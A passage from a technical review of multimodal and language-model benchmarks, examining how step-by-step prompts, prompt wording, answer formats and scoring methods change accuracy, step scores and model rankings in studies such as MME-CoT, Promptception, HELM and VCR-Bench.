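| Comparing several images | Reasoning | 200 | +4.9 |
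| Mathematics | Reasoning | 200 | +6.1 |

The pattern agrees with MME-CoT's, and the reasoning gains are much more convincing than MME-CoT's average gain of 0.1. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models often gained and smaller ones often lost, which also fits the earlier results.

The individual figures are less certain than the pattern. Again assuming that two runs disagree on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error for one model on 200 questions is about 6 points. Averaging 14 models reduces it, but by less than it would if each model had its own questions. Jin and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, so a second run would have given somewhat different answers.

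The figure for locating objects may also be affected by a flaw in the prompts. Both prompts for that task call for the letter of one of "the given choices" and then the coordinates of a box around the object, but there are no choices. This could affect what a model writes, and the effect might be larger or smaller when the model also has to write out its reasoning.

One of the paper's examples shows how writing out steps can hurt counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked how many items are in a picture of nine, lists seven objects and answers seven. Once it has written the list, it is likely to count the entries, so the total leaves out any object it missed. Steps can also lead to a wrong answer on a reasoning task. When asked directly for the missing number in a hexagon puzzle, GPT-4o correctly answers 3. When it reasons first, it tries several patterns, writes that the answer must be 6, and finally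 gives 8.

Jin and colleagues suggest that models gradually stop checking the image as they reason. They cut each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered what it had seen and where it reconsidered its reasoning. Models reconsidered their reasoning most often around the middle of the trace, but reconsidered the image less and less as the trace went on. Their attention also shifted from the image to the text they had already written. This would explain why an early misreading often goes uncorrected, though the evidence is only correlational.

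Classifying a task as perception or reasoning is a judgement. Counting is classed as perception here, and answering step by step makes it worse. Yet GPT-4o gained 25 points on counting across several images in MME-CoT's first pass, and MME-CoT classes a question about yellow cars in six pictures as reasoning. "Steps hurt perception" is probably too broad a rule, since counting can be classed as either.

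The paper also compares reasoning models that do not answer directly with the ordinary models their developers started from. Five open reasoning models showed only small average gains over their originals. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained much more, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. This comparison needs no direct-answer prompt, but the two models in each pair differ in training as well as output length.

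### Five compulsory steps about a video

A stricter demand for steps can lower scores further. In *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Video-MME, a set of 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos. They gave 300 questions to the 32B model and 396 to the 7B model, with each set spread evenly over 12 task types. Under the direct prompt, the models had to give only the letter of the answer. Under the other, they had to write at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame of the video, and then the answer on its own line.

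The size of the loss depends on how a program extracts the answer from the reply. Fan and colleagues used two methods. The strict one accepts a letter only where a final answer should be, such as after "Answer:" or alone at the end. The lenient one also accepts the last A, B, C or D anywhere in the reply.

| Model | Reading method | Direct | Five steps | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
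| 32B | Strict | 61.7 | 56.3 | −5.3 | 0.048 |
| 32B | Lenient | 61.7 | 59.3 | −2.3 | 0.43 |
| 7B | Strict | 59.1 | 51.8 | −7.3 | 0.003 |
| 7B | Lenient | 59.1 | 53.3 | −5.8 | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the prompt made no difference. After a correction for the four tests, only the strict result for the 7B model stays below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fan and colleagues say that they chose the strict method as their main one after seeing the data.

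More than half of the 32B model's loss under the strict method comes from formatting. The method found an answer in every direct reply but in only 87% of the step-by-step replies, and it marks the rest as wrong. On the 262 questions where it could read the model's answer under every prompt, the steps appear to raise the score by 3 points. That estimate has its own bias, because the excluded questions may be ones the model had trouble with. The safest conclusion is that answering in five steps didn't clearly help the 32B model and probably hurt the 7B model somewhat.

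The published intervals also imply that, for the 7B model under the lenient method, roughly 55 right answers became wrong and roughly 30 wrong answers became right, for a net loss of 6 points. In total, the answers to a little over a fifth of the questions changed, which is close to the guess used above for MME-CoT. None of these changes come from random word choice, because Fan and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next word.

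A third prompt asked for the answer first and then five steps to justify it. Under the lenient method, the 7B model scored 0.8 points below its direct result with this prompt, and 5.8 points below when the steps came first. This suggests that reasoning before the answer lowers the score, while asking for a long reply does little harm. Under the strict method, however, the answer-first prompt lowered the score by 3.8 points, so the evidence is mixed.

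One possible explanation is that the steps had little to do with the video. Fan and colleagues tested this by replacing the video with another from the same type of task and asking the same question again. Boilerplate steps would hardly change, but the old and new traces had very few words in common. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary), they scored 0.14 for the 32B model and 0.12 for the 7B model. The final answer changed in 67% and 60% of cases, respectively. For example, the 32B model described two Spider-Men drinking tea in the original video, but when it was shown a baseball game instead, it replied that none of the options applied.

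The overlap score exaggerates the effect a little, since shuffling the frames of the original video alone lowered it to 0.36 and 0.32. But the example and the changed answers show that the models were using the video. A trace can describe the right video and still lead to a worse answer, so grading its observations as accurate doesn't show that writing the trace helped.

The experiment covers one family of models, one benchmark and one unusually demanding prompt. The prompt requires five steps with a frame for each, which is much more specific than MME-CoT's instruction to "include all your intermediate reasoning process", and some questions may not take five steps to answer.

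### Answers that come before the steps

If a model already favours an answer before it writes anything, the steps it writes may have little to do with how it reached that answer. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for this early preference on three sets of questions: ChartQA (reading charts), CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple objects) and CV-Bench (a broader test of visual skills).

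They first compared accuracy under the two kinds of prompt. Steps made the results worse in all six comparisons.

| Questions | Number tested | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | Step by step | InternVL3.5-4B, direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,500 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| CLEVR | 2,000 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| CV-Bench | 1,140 | 70.8 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 |

These sets are larger than MME-CoT's, so smaller changes in score can be distinguished from chance. If runs again differ on a fifth of the questions, the margins of error are between 2.0 and 2.6 points. Both ChartQA losses and Qwen's loss on CV-Bench are larger than that. The CLEVR losses are too small to distinguish from chance.

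The length limits may account for some of the loss. Sinha and colleagues limited Qwen's step-by-step replies to 256 tokens, or word fragments. A reply cut off before it reached an answer would have counted as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point.

To find out when a model settles on an answer, they cut its trace off after each fragment, added "Therefore the answer is", and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In the café example, they would do this before the model had written anything, again after it had counted the coffees, and after each later step. If the probability of €13 rose only from 0.9 to 0.95, the steps added little, but if it rose from 0.1 to 0.95, the model probably needed them.

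They turn this into an early-commitment score, which averages the log-probability of the correct answer over the whole trace and subtracts the same average for a meaningless filler token. A higher score means that the model favoured the correct answer earlier. These are the scores on the traces the models wrote themselves:

| Model | ChartQA accuracy, step by step | Early commitment, ChartQA | CLEVR | CV-Bench |
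|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.4 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 82.2 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.6 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In every family, the smaller model commits earlier. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't probabilities. InternVL3.5-4B scores 0.97 on CV-Bench but gets 40% of the questions wrong, so 0.97 can't be the average probability it assigned to the right answer.

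Because the score tracks the correct answer, it reflects a model's ability as well as its early commitment to an answer. A model that can read a simple chart at a glance will favour the right number from the start, which is not a fault. But ability can't explain all of the differences in score. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma 3 12B have almost the same accuracy on ChartQA, yet they score 0.94 and 0.41.

Sinha and colleagues think that committing to an answer early is part of the reason reasoning steps fail to help, but their training experiment gives this only weak support. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on worked solutions for CLEVR, then added a penalty for favouring the answer too early. The early-commitment score fell from 0.90 to 0.69, but accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 84.7%, or ten questions in 2,000. Rewarding the model instead for attending to the image while it reasoned raised accuracy to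 85.6%, and using both gave 86.5%. The model's failure to keep attending to the image therefore looks like the bigger problem.

### Reading a trace as the cause of an answer

Early commitment makes it unsafe to read a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer, though people naturally read it that way. If a model would have said €13 before counting a single cup, it may have written its description of the cups and prices to fit that answer. The total may then not have depended on the description, whether or not the description was correct.

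The steps can still matter. A model can lean towards one answer at the start and reach a different one by the end, as GPT-4o did with the hexagon. In the video experiment, asking for steps changed whether the 7B model was right on about a fifth of the questions. So the steps probably affect the answer on some questions but not on others, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

MME-CoT's recall can't separate these cases either, because the judge credits a reference step whether it comes before or after the answer. A model that gave the right answer first and then justified it well could get full recall, even though the justification couldn't have influenced the answer.

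Jiang and colleagues already require two runs, one with a direct prompt and one with a step-by-step prompt. When a model gets a question right in both runs, it evidently didn't need to write the steps down. When it gets a question right only with the step-by-step prompt, the steps are more likely to have helped, although a few of these cases will be luck. Reporting step recall and precision separately for these two groups of questions would give a better idea of whether a high score reflects reasoning that the model used or an explanation that it could have left out.

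## Changing the wording of the prompt

MME-CoT uses one direct prompt and one step-by-step prompt, but there are many ways to word either. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) measured how much the wording affects answer accuracy. They wrote 61 prompts for multiple-choice questions and tested them on eight open vision-language models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from MMStar (1,500 questions about single images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions in 30 subjects) and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos, though the closed models saw only 100 of the videos).

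Ismithdeen and colleagues found that minor differences in phrasing could change accuracy by up to 15%. Their prompts fall into 15 categories. Some change the spelling or layout of the instruction, while others ask for step-by-step reasoning, offer a $100 tip or tell the model to act as a careless student.

### Leaving room to reason

The changes that mattered most for the closed models concerned the form of the answer. These are accuracies on the four-choice version of MMMU-Pro:

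| Instruction | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond only with the letter | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Respond only with the correct option, formatted as a letter | 53.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Answer in the format "Answer: LETTER" | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Put "Answer: LETTER" on the last line | 66.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 |
| Think step by step before answering | 66.5 | 65.9 | 58.8 |

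GPT-4o scores 13.5 points higher with the prompt in the fourth row than with the one in the first, although neither mentions reasoning. The fourth prompt specifies only the last line of the reply, so the model can write anything before it. Both closed models do about as well with this prompt as when they are told to think step by step, probably because they reason unless the prompt rules it out. Much of their "prompt sensitivity" is therefore the difference between direct and step-by-step answers, even when the prompt doesn't mention reasoning.

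The score of InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, hardly changes. As a result, the model leads both closed models under the first two prompts and trails them by about 8 points under the last two. A researcher who wanted a neutral multiple-choice prompt could reasonably have picked any of the first four.

Superficial changes had much less effect. GPT-4o scored 53.5 with the simplest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly". Misspelling the instruction gave 53.7, jumbling the word order gave 54.4, and writing everything in capitals gave 52.2. Scrambling the punctuation had a larger effect, raising the score to 57.0.

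The answer format may also explain some of the paper's stranger recommendations. Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that threatening closed models with penalties helps, while telling them to beat a competitor hurts. But the penalty prompts specify the format "Answer: LETTER", and the competition prompts specify the letter alone. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o averages 60.4 with the four penalty prompts, slightly below the 61.3 it gets with the same answer format and no threat. It averages 55.4 with the three competition prompts, slightly above the 53.2 it gets with a bare-letter prompt. Competition may do some harm on MMStar, where two of the three prompts scored 4 to 5 points below the bare-letter prompt.

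### Open and closed models

To find out which categories matter, Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated how much each model's accuracy varied within each category. They called a category highly sensitive for open models if at least five of the eight had a standard deviation above 0.78 points. Six categories qualified:

- structured layouts such as JSON
- step-by-step prompts
- hints and expressions of uncertainty
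- prompts that name an audience
- role-play
- answer formats

For the closed models, the standard deviation exceeded the threshold in every category. But the threshold is the median of all the standard deviations, so about half of them had to be above it.

The paper attributes the difference to training, because developers of closed models put more work into making them follow instructions, so changing the instruction has more effect. The clearest example is the careless-student prompt, which cut Gemini's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 58.3 to 18.3. That is worse than guessing among four choices, so Gemini must have been avoiding answers it would otherwise have given. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 45.8 to 45.1, but this stability isn't much of a strength, because the model largely failed to follow the instruction to do badly.

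Small open models sometimes failed for a different reason. InternVL2.5-1B answered some prompts with the placeholder "$LETTER" instead of a letter. When a prompt threatened it with penalties for bad formatting, it copied out part of the threat, and its accuracy on MVBench fell from 60.6 to 37.5. The dollar sign also made GPT-4o refuse more questions, so the researchers removed it from all of GPT-4o's prompts. They also left GPT-4o's refusals out of its accuracy instead of counting them as wrong. Its prompts and scoring therefore differed from those of the other models.

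For open models, Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend a short, direct instruction, clear labels for the question and options, and no JSON or step-by-step reasoning. For closed models, they recommend leaving room to reason and paying attention to how the prompt requests the answer, while layout and spelling matter little. To measure a model's general performance, they drop the best and worst 10% of prompts and average the scores on the rest. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the simplest prompt but by only 0.1 on this trimmed average.

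### Four ways to ask for steps

Four of the 61 prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, which makes them the most relevant to MME-CoT. One just says to think step by step. Another asks for two approaches and a comparison between them. A third asks the model to study the image, abstract the key concepts, and then reason from them. The last asks the model to go through the question in manageable parts, "summarizing and analyzing" along the way.

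These are the results on MMStar:

| Step-by-step prompt | InternVL2.5-38B | GPT-4o | InternVL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 68.0 | 63.2 | +4.8 |
| Two approaches, compared | 59.5 | 62.5 | −3.0 |
| Three set stages | 67.6 | 64.8 | +2.8 |
| Manageable parts | 62.9 | 64.5 | −1.6 |

The leader changes with the wording, even though every prompt asks for reasoning. If the two models disagree on 30% of the questions, the 95% margin of error for a lead is about 2.8 points. InternVL's 4.8-point lead is then clearly outside the margin, GPT-4o's 3-point lead is just outside it, and the other two leads could be due to chance. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o leads under all four prompts.

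Nearly all the variation in scores comes from InternVL. GPT-4o's score stays within 2.3 points on MMStar, and Gemini's within 2.1. The exact wording of the prompt seems to have little effect on the answers of models that reason well when asked.

InternVL's results are harder to interpret because the published list gives two alternative endings for each prompt. The first tells the model to "Respond only with" the letter, which contradicts the request for steps. The second asks for the answer on the last line, which leaves room for the steps. The open models probably got the first ending, at least some of the time. For instance, MiniCPM-V 2.6 answered the two-approaches prompt with "$LETTER", and the dollar sign appears only in the first ending. GPT-4o's high scores suggest that it got the second.

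If so, the finding that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help open models is less well supported, since those models may never have written any reasoning. Results with the last-line prompt give it some separate support, however. That prompt gave every model room to reason, yet InternVL2.5-8B scored 3 points lower with it than with the simplest prompt on MMStar, and 4.1 points lower on MMMU-Pro.

### When a better prompt changes the ranking

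A prompt can raise every score without affecting a comparison. It changes the ranking only if it helps one model more than another by enough to overturn the original lead. In this made-up example, model A leads by 3 points under the first prompt:

| | First prompt | Second prompt, equal gains | Second prompt, unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 | 62 |
| Model B | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| A's lead | +3 | +3 | −3 |

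The average gain is almost the same in both cases, so it says nothing about whether the ranking is safe. The new lead depends on the difference between the gains:

new lead = old lead + A's gain − B's gain

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, looked for unequal gains on HELM, a public framework from Stanford for comparing language models. Their study uses text only. They ran six models on seven sets of questions, covering general reasoning, mathematics and medicine, with five prompting methods:

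- HELM's usual prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning.
- The same instruction in a more structured layout.
- That layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- A step-by-step prompt with up to three worked examples, which a program picks by trying random combinations.
- A step-by-step prompt in which a program also rewrites the instruction.

The two search methods used training questions that were separate from the test questions. The table gives each model's average over the seven sets. The last column gives each model's highest average among the four new methods.

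| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | Step by step | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The models with the most room to improve gained the most. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6 points. o3 Mini gained only 2.3, probably because it is a reasoning model. Its lead over Claude fell from 6.1 points to 3.4.

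The overall order of the six models is the same in every column and under both search methods. But Aali and colleagues found changes in the ranking on five of the seven individual sets of questions. On grade-school mathematics, Gemini led GPT-4o by 2.9 points with HELM's prompt and trailed by 6.5 when each model had its best prompt. On medical calculations, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude became a 0.6-point deficit. Most of that lead arose because o3 Mini reasons automatically and Claude hadn't been asked to.

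Better prompts can also widen the gap between two models' scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

These comparisons slightly favour the best-prompt results, because Aali and colleagues picked each model's highest score from several noisy test scores, and the highest tends to be partly luck. Some of the reversals are also small. Claude overtook o3 Mini by 2.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad reasoning test, but the two scores had margins of error of about 2.4 and 3.1 points.

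### One prompt for all models or the best for each

Most benchmarks, including MME-CoT, use one prompt for every model. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and gives no developer extra help. It also reflects how people use these models, since few people test several wordings before asking a question. HELM's creators similarly chose simple, generic prompts because they didn't want models to need "model-specific incantations", a phrase Aali and colleagues quote.

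But the same prompt may be unfair to some models. If one model reasons automatically and another only when asked, a prompt that doesn't mention reasoning handicaps the second. A fixed prompt may also happen to resemble the examples one developer used in training. Giving each model its best prompt avoids these problems and comes closer to measuring what the model can do, which matters to a company that will tune its prompts.

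But the result then depends on how thoroughly someone searched for a prompt. A developer could try a thousand prompts for its own model and five for a rival's. Aali and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming and suggest reporting how much searching went into each score. They also recommend publishing results under several prompts, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on any one of them.

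Their own results suggest that extensive searching isn't always worthwhile. Across all models and question sets, average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% when they added step-by-step reasoning to the structured layout. The search methods added more than 1,700 tokens to each question but raised the average only to 66.3%. In a separate test on medical calculations, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% over three prompts without step-by-step reasoning and 21.7% over three with it, and its scores varied much less among the prompts with reasoning. If every model gets a clear request to reason, the choice between a fixed prompt and individual ones may matter less for accuracy.

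For step scores, choosing the best prompt for each model is harder to justify, because a prompt can raise F1 just by making the model write more down. If developers could choose their own prompts for MME-CoT, they would have an incentive to ask for every observation and intermediate result. Running the same few prompts on every model and publishing all the results would be a better compromise.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

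Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven language models on six sets of text questions, using 12 wordings of the prompt for each set. They scored the answers twice, once with a rigid automatic method and once with a language model as judge.

For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, without reading a full reply. This can be inaccurate when the prompt specifies a phrasing. One of the 12 prompts tells the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction won't start with a letter, so the probabilities it gives the letters at that point may poorly predict which option it would choose. For questions about stories, the rigid method counts the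 words that an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years".

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and half a point with a judge.

The models' rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each prompt and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

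| Questions | Models compared | Rigid method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The two methods agree on MATH because its automatic scorer recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem is therefore bad matching, which a well-designed program can avoid without a judge.

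The GPQA result is less reassuring, because the order of the four open models varied a good deal between prompts even with a judge. Adding the three closed models raises the correlation to 0.90, but this may only mean that strong models outscore weak ones under every prompt. People often use a leaderboard to find out which of two similar models is better, and the prompt still seems to affect that comparison.

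Answers to individual questions can also change while the average stays stable. To check the judge, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 prompts. The model was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the students' marks as evidence that wording has little effect, which is fair for the averages but less so for a single trace that a paper prints as an example.

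Errors in matching answers can't explain the main results in *Promptception*. Ismithdeen and colleagues used a language model to read any answer that their program couldn't, and in a manual check on MMStar, the extraction was correct more than 99% of the time for both InternVL2.5-38B and GPT-4o.

In the HELM study, Llama 3.3's score on GPQA rose from 40.4% to 55.8% when Aali and colleagues put the same instruction into a new layout, without asking for any reasoning. A layout could conceivably help a model that much, but part of the gain may have come about because HELM did not read some of Llama's original answers correctly.

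The three studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish rewording a prompt from changing the task. *Flaw or Artifact?* uses 12 prompts for each set, which mostly rephrase the same request. The large effects in the other two studies come mainly from prompts that determine whether a model reasons before it answers. Interpreting the models' answers correctly during scoring removes much of the effect of rewording, but not the effect of changing whether the model reasons first.

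### Models that skip the steps

There is a similar pattern on questions with images in *MULTI* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 18,000 questions, mostly from Chinese exams. The researchers tested eight models on a hard subset of 500 questions with four prompts: the original, an English translation, a version without the opening sentence about the subject and question type, and a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scores are percentages of the available points.

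| Model | Original | English | No opening sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.9 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.3 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.4 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 36.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
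| GPT-4o mini | 18.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 30.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the prompt mostly doesn't change the models' ranking. That is true of the two rewordings, which don't change the order of any two models. But the step-by-step prompt puts Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B, though only by 1.5 points on 500 questions, and drops Qwen2-VL-7B from third place to sixth.

Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell 8.9 points, from 40.0 with the original prompt to 31.1. The paper attributes this to the model answering directly in about 40% of cases instead of writing out the steps as asked, but that can't be the whole explanation. Skipping the steps should have left its score on those questions about where it was. If it did, the model must have averaged only about 25 on the remaining 60%. Either writing out the steps lowered its score substantially, or the new prompt also made its direct answers worse.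 The first possibility fits the results on MME-CoT, where step-by-step answers also lowered this model's accuracy.

Skipped steps matter even more when a benchmark grades the reasoning. In MME-CoT, a correct answer with no steps has a recall of only about 0.22. Suppose a model has a recall of 0.50 whenever it writes out its steps. If it skips them on 40% of questions, its average recall falls to about 0.39, even if all its answers without steps are correct. The score would then partly measure how often the model follows the instruction. Benchmarks could report how many traces contain no reasoning and give the step scores with and without those traces.

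Some newer models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and it can matter as much as the prompt. *MME-Reasoning* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several models both ways on 1,188 logic questions with images. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL scored 47.5% with its thinking mode off and 59.9% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 33.3% to 34.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Seed1.5-VL's lead is therefore 14 points with thinking off and 26 with it on, so a comparison of the two models needs to state the setting as well as the prompt.

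### From answers to step scores

All five of these studies score final answers, so their results may not carry over to step scores. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* gave stable results partly because its instructions told it to ignore any explanation and look only at the final choice. A judge that grades steps has to read the explanation, which is the part of a reply most likely to change when the prompt is reworded.

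GPT-4o's answers on MMStar were almost equally accurate under all four step-by-step prompts, but its reasoning traces may have been very different. A model that follows the two-approaches prompt writes two solutions. The second might include a reference step that the first left out, which would raise recall. It might also contain incorrect steps, which would lower precision. F1 could therefore rise or fall even if accuracy stayed the same.

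Researchers could test whether model rankings depend on the prompt's wording by using MME-CoT's existing questions, reference steps and judge. They would run every model with several step-by-step prompts, repeating each run at least once to measure how much the scores vary by chance. If all the models' step scores rose or fell together, a single prompt would be enough to rank them. If the gaps between models changed more between prompts than between repeated runs, a ranking from one prompt would hold only for that prompt.

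## VCR-Bench and M3CoTBench apply step scoring to video and medical images

VCR-Bench and M3CoTBench soon extended MME-CoT's method from ordinary images to videos and medical images, respectively. Like MME-CoT, both take their step scores from a single step-by-step prompt.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VCR-Bench*, took 859 videos from existing benchmarks and paired them with 1,034 questions. The videos range from clips of under a minute to recordings of more than half an hour. There are seven kinds of task:

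- putting events in order
- counting events
- finding when something happens
- locating an object at a given moment
- following movement through a scene
- explaining the plot
- applying subject knowledge

Most of the questions need the video. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 51.7% right with the full video, 25.2% with one frame and 13.8% with only the text.

Gemini 2.0 drafted the reference steps, and people checked them. The 4,078 steps average 3.9 per question. About 68% are perception steps, which record something visible and usually give the time it happens. The rest are reasoning steps, which draw a conclusion.

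The prompt is "Please provide a step-by-step solution to the given question." It doesn't specify the order, format or number of steps. It also doesn't mention times, although the definition of recall requires accurate timing.

GPT-4o is again the judge, and its instructions for recall are almost the same as MME-CoT's. Precision is the number of correct steps divided by the total number of correct and incorrect steps. This total is supposed to exclude steps that can't be judged correct or incorrect from the reference solution, but as in MME-CoT, the instructions also let the judge mark a reasonable step as correct when it has no direct match in that solution.

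### Timing a basketball practice

One question asks when a man in a video "shoots and makes a basket several times". The correct answer is 13 to 54 seconds, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B answers 25 to 45. Qi and colleagues score such answers by dividing the overlap between the two intervals by the total time they cover, which here gives 20/41, or 0.49. An answer must score more than 0.7 to count as correct, so this one is wrong.

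The reference solution has eight steps, covering the dribbling at the start, five baskets, a closing text screen and the conclusion. The judge finds three of these steps in the trace, for a recall of 0.38. It also splits the trace into eight steps and passes five, for a precision of 0.63.

Three of those five steps are only plans, such as looking for moments when the player shoots, but the judge accepts them as logical deductions. In another printed example, the judge drops a model's advice to watch the video carefully as redundant. If it had dropped the three plans too, precision would have been 2/5 and F1 would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.39. A model that starts with a list of plans can therefore gain precision without describing anything in the video.

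VCR-Bench's judge, like MME-CoT's, gets only text. In one example, it rejects a step because "there is no scene of running and dodging in the video", though it couldn't check the video. The human graders for *MINERVA* (2025), another video benchmark with reference traces, didn't have to watch the videos either, because they used the traces instead.

### How closely F1 follows accuracy

These are the overall results for 8 of the 19 models:

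| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0 | 62.1 | 57.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.5 | 53.8 | 50.5 | 37.9 |
| Aria-25B | 23.9 | 56.0 | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 18.1 | 56.4 | 27.3 | 32.5 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.6 | 66.0 | 21.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 3.6 | 52.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

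Across all 19 models, the correlation between F1 and accuracy is 0.89. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that their scoring is valid.

Much of that correlation comes from five closed models that do well on both measures and two open models, Llama-3.2 and mPLUG-Owl3, that do very badly on both. Among the other 12 open models, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.36, which falls to about 0.10 without Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Correlations tend to shrink when the models are more alike, and 12 models is a small sample. Still, F1 is a poor guide to which of two middling open models answers more questions correctly.

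Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Aria-25B show why. Their accuracy is almost the same and Aria's precision is slightly higher, but Qwen's F1 is 17 points higher because its recall is twice as high. Qi and colleagues give a likely reason for gaps like this. Some models, including LLaVA-Video-7B, don't follow the step-by-step prompt well and typically write only one or two steps. The Qwen2.5-VL models follow it better and write fuller traces.

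Short traces also complicate the paper's finding that models are worse at perception than at reasoning, with an average F1 of 33.5 on perception steps and 42.5 on reasoning steps. LLaVA-Video-7B, for example, has a perception precision of 95.7 but a recall of 11.1. The judge marked nearly all of its perception steps correct, but there were few of them.

A terse model does better on reasoning steps than on perception steps because the final conclusion counts as a reasoning step. Each question has only about 1.25 reasoning steps, so if every solution ends with a conclusion, conclusions make up around 80% of reasoning steps. The six models with an overall F1 above 50 write more, and they average 55.1 on perception and 55.5 on reasoning. The apparent weakness in perception may therefore come mostly from what models leave out.

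### Medical steps in four parts

*M3CoTBench* has 1,079 medical questions, with images from 55 public datasets. The images cover 24 types of examination, including X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound, retinal photography, several kinds of endoscopy and microscopy of stained tissue.

Six of M3CoTBench's 13 tasks mainly test visual perception: naming the examination type, judging image quality, recognizing a structure, recognizing a marked region, counting and locating. The other seven require more medical knowledge: diagnosing, grading severity, identifying symptoms, finding causes, explaining function, predicting how a disease will develop and choosing what to do next.

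GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps from the image, the question, the answer and the original dataset's labels. GPT-4o then merged the drafts. A medically trained student corrected the merged steps, GPT-4o checked them again, and medical experts reviewed the steps it flagged and then read through every item. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

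The steps follow a fixed pattern, which the developers checked in interviews with clinicians from five hospitals:

1. the type of examination
2. the key visual features
3. the main conclusion, such as a diagnosis
4. further analysis, such as treatment options

Diagnosis questions leave out the fourth part, and questions about the type of examination use only the first two.

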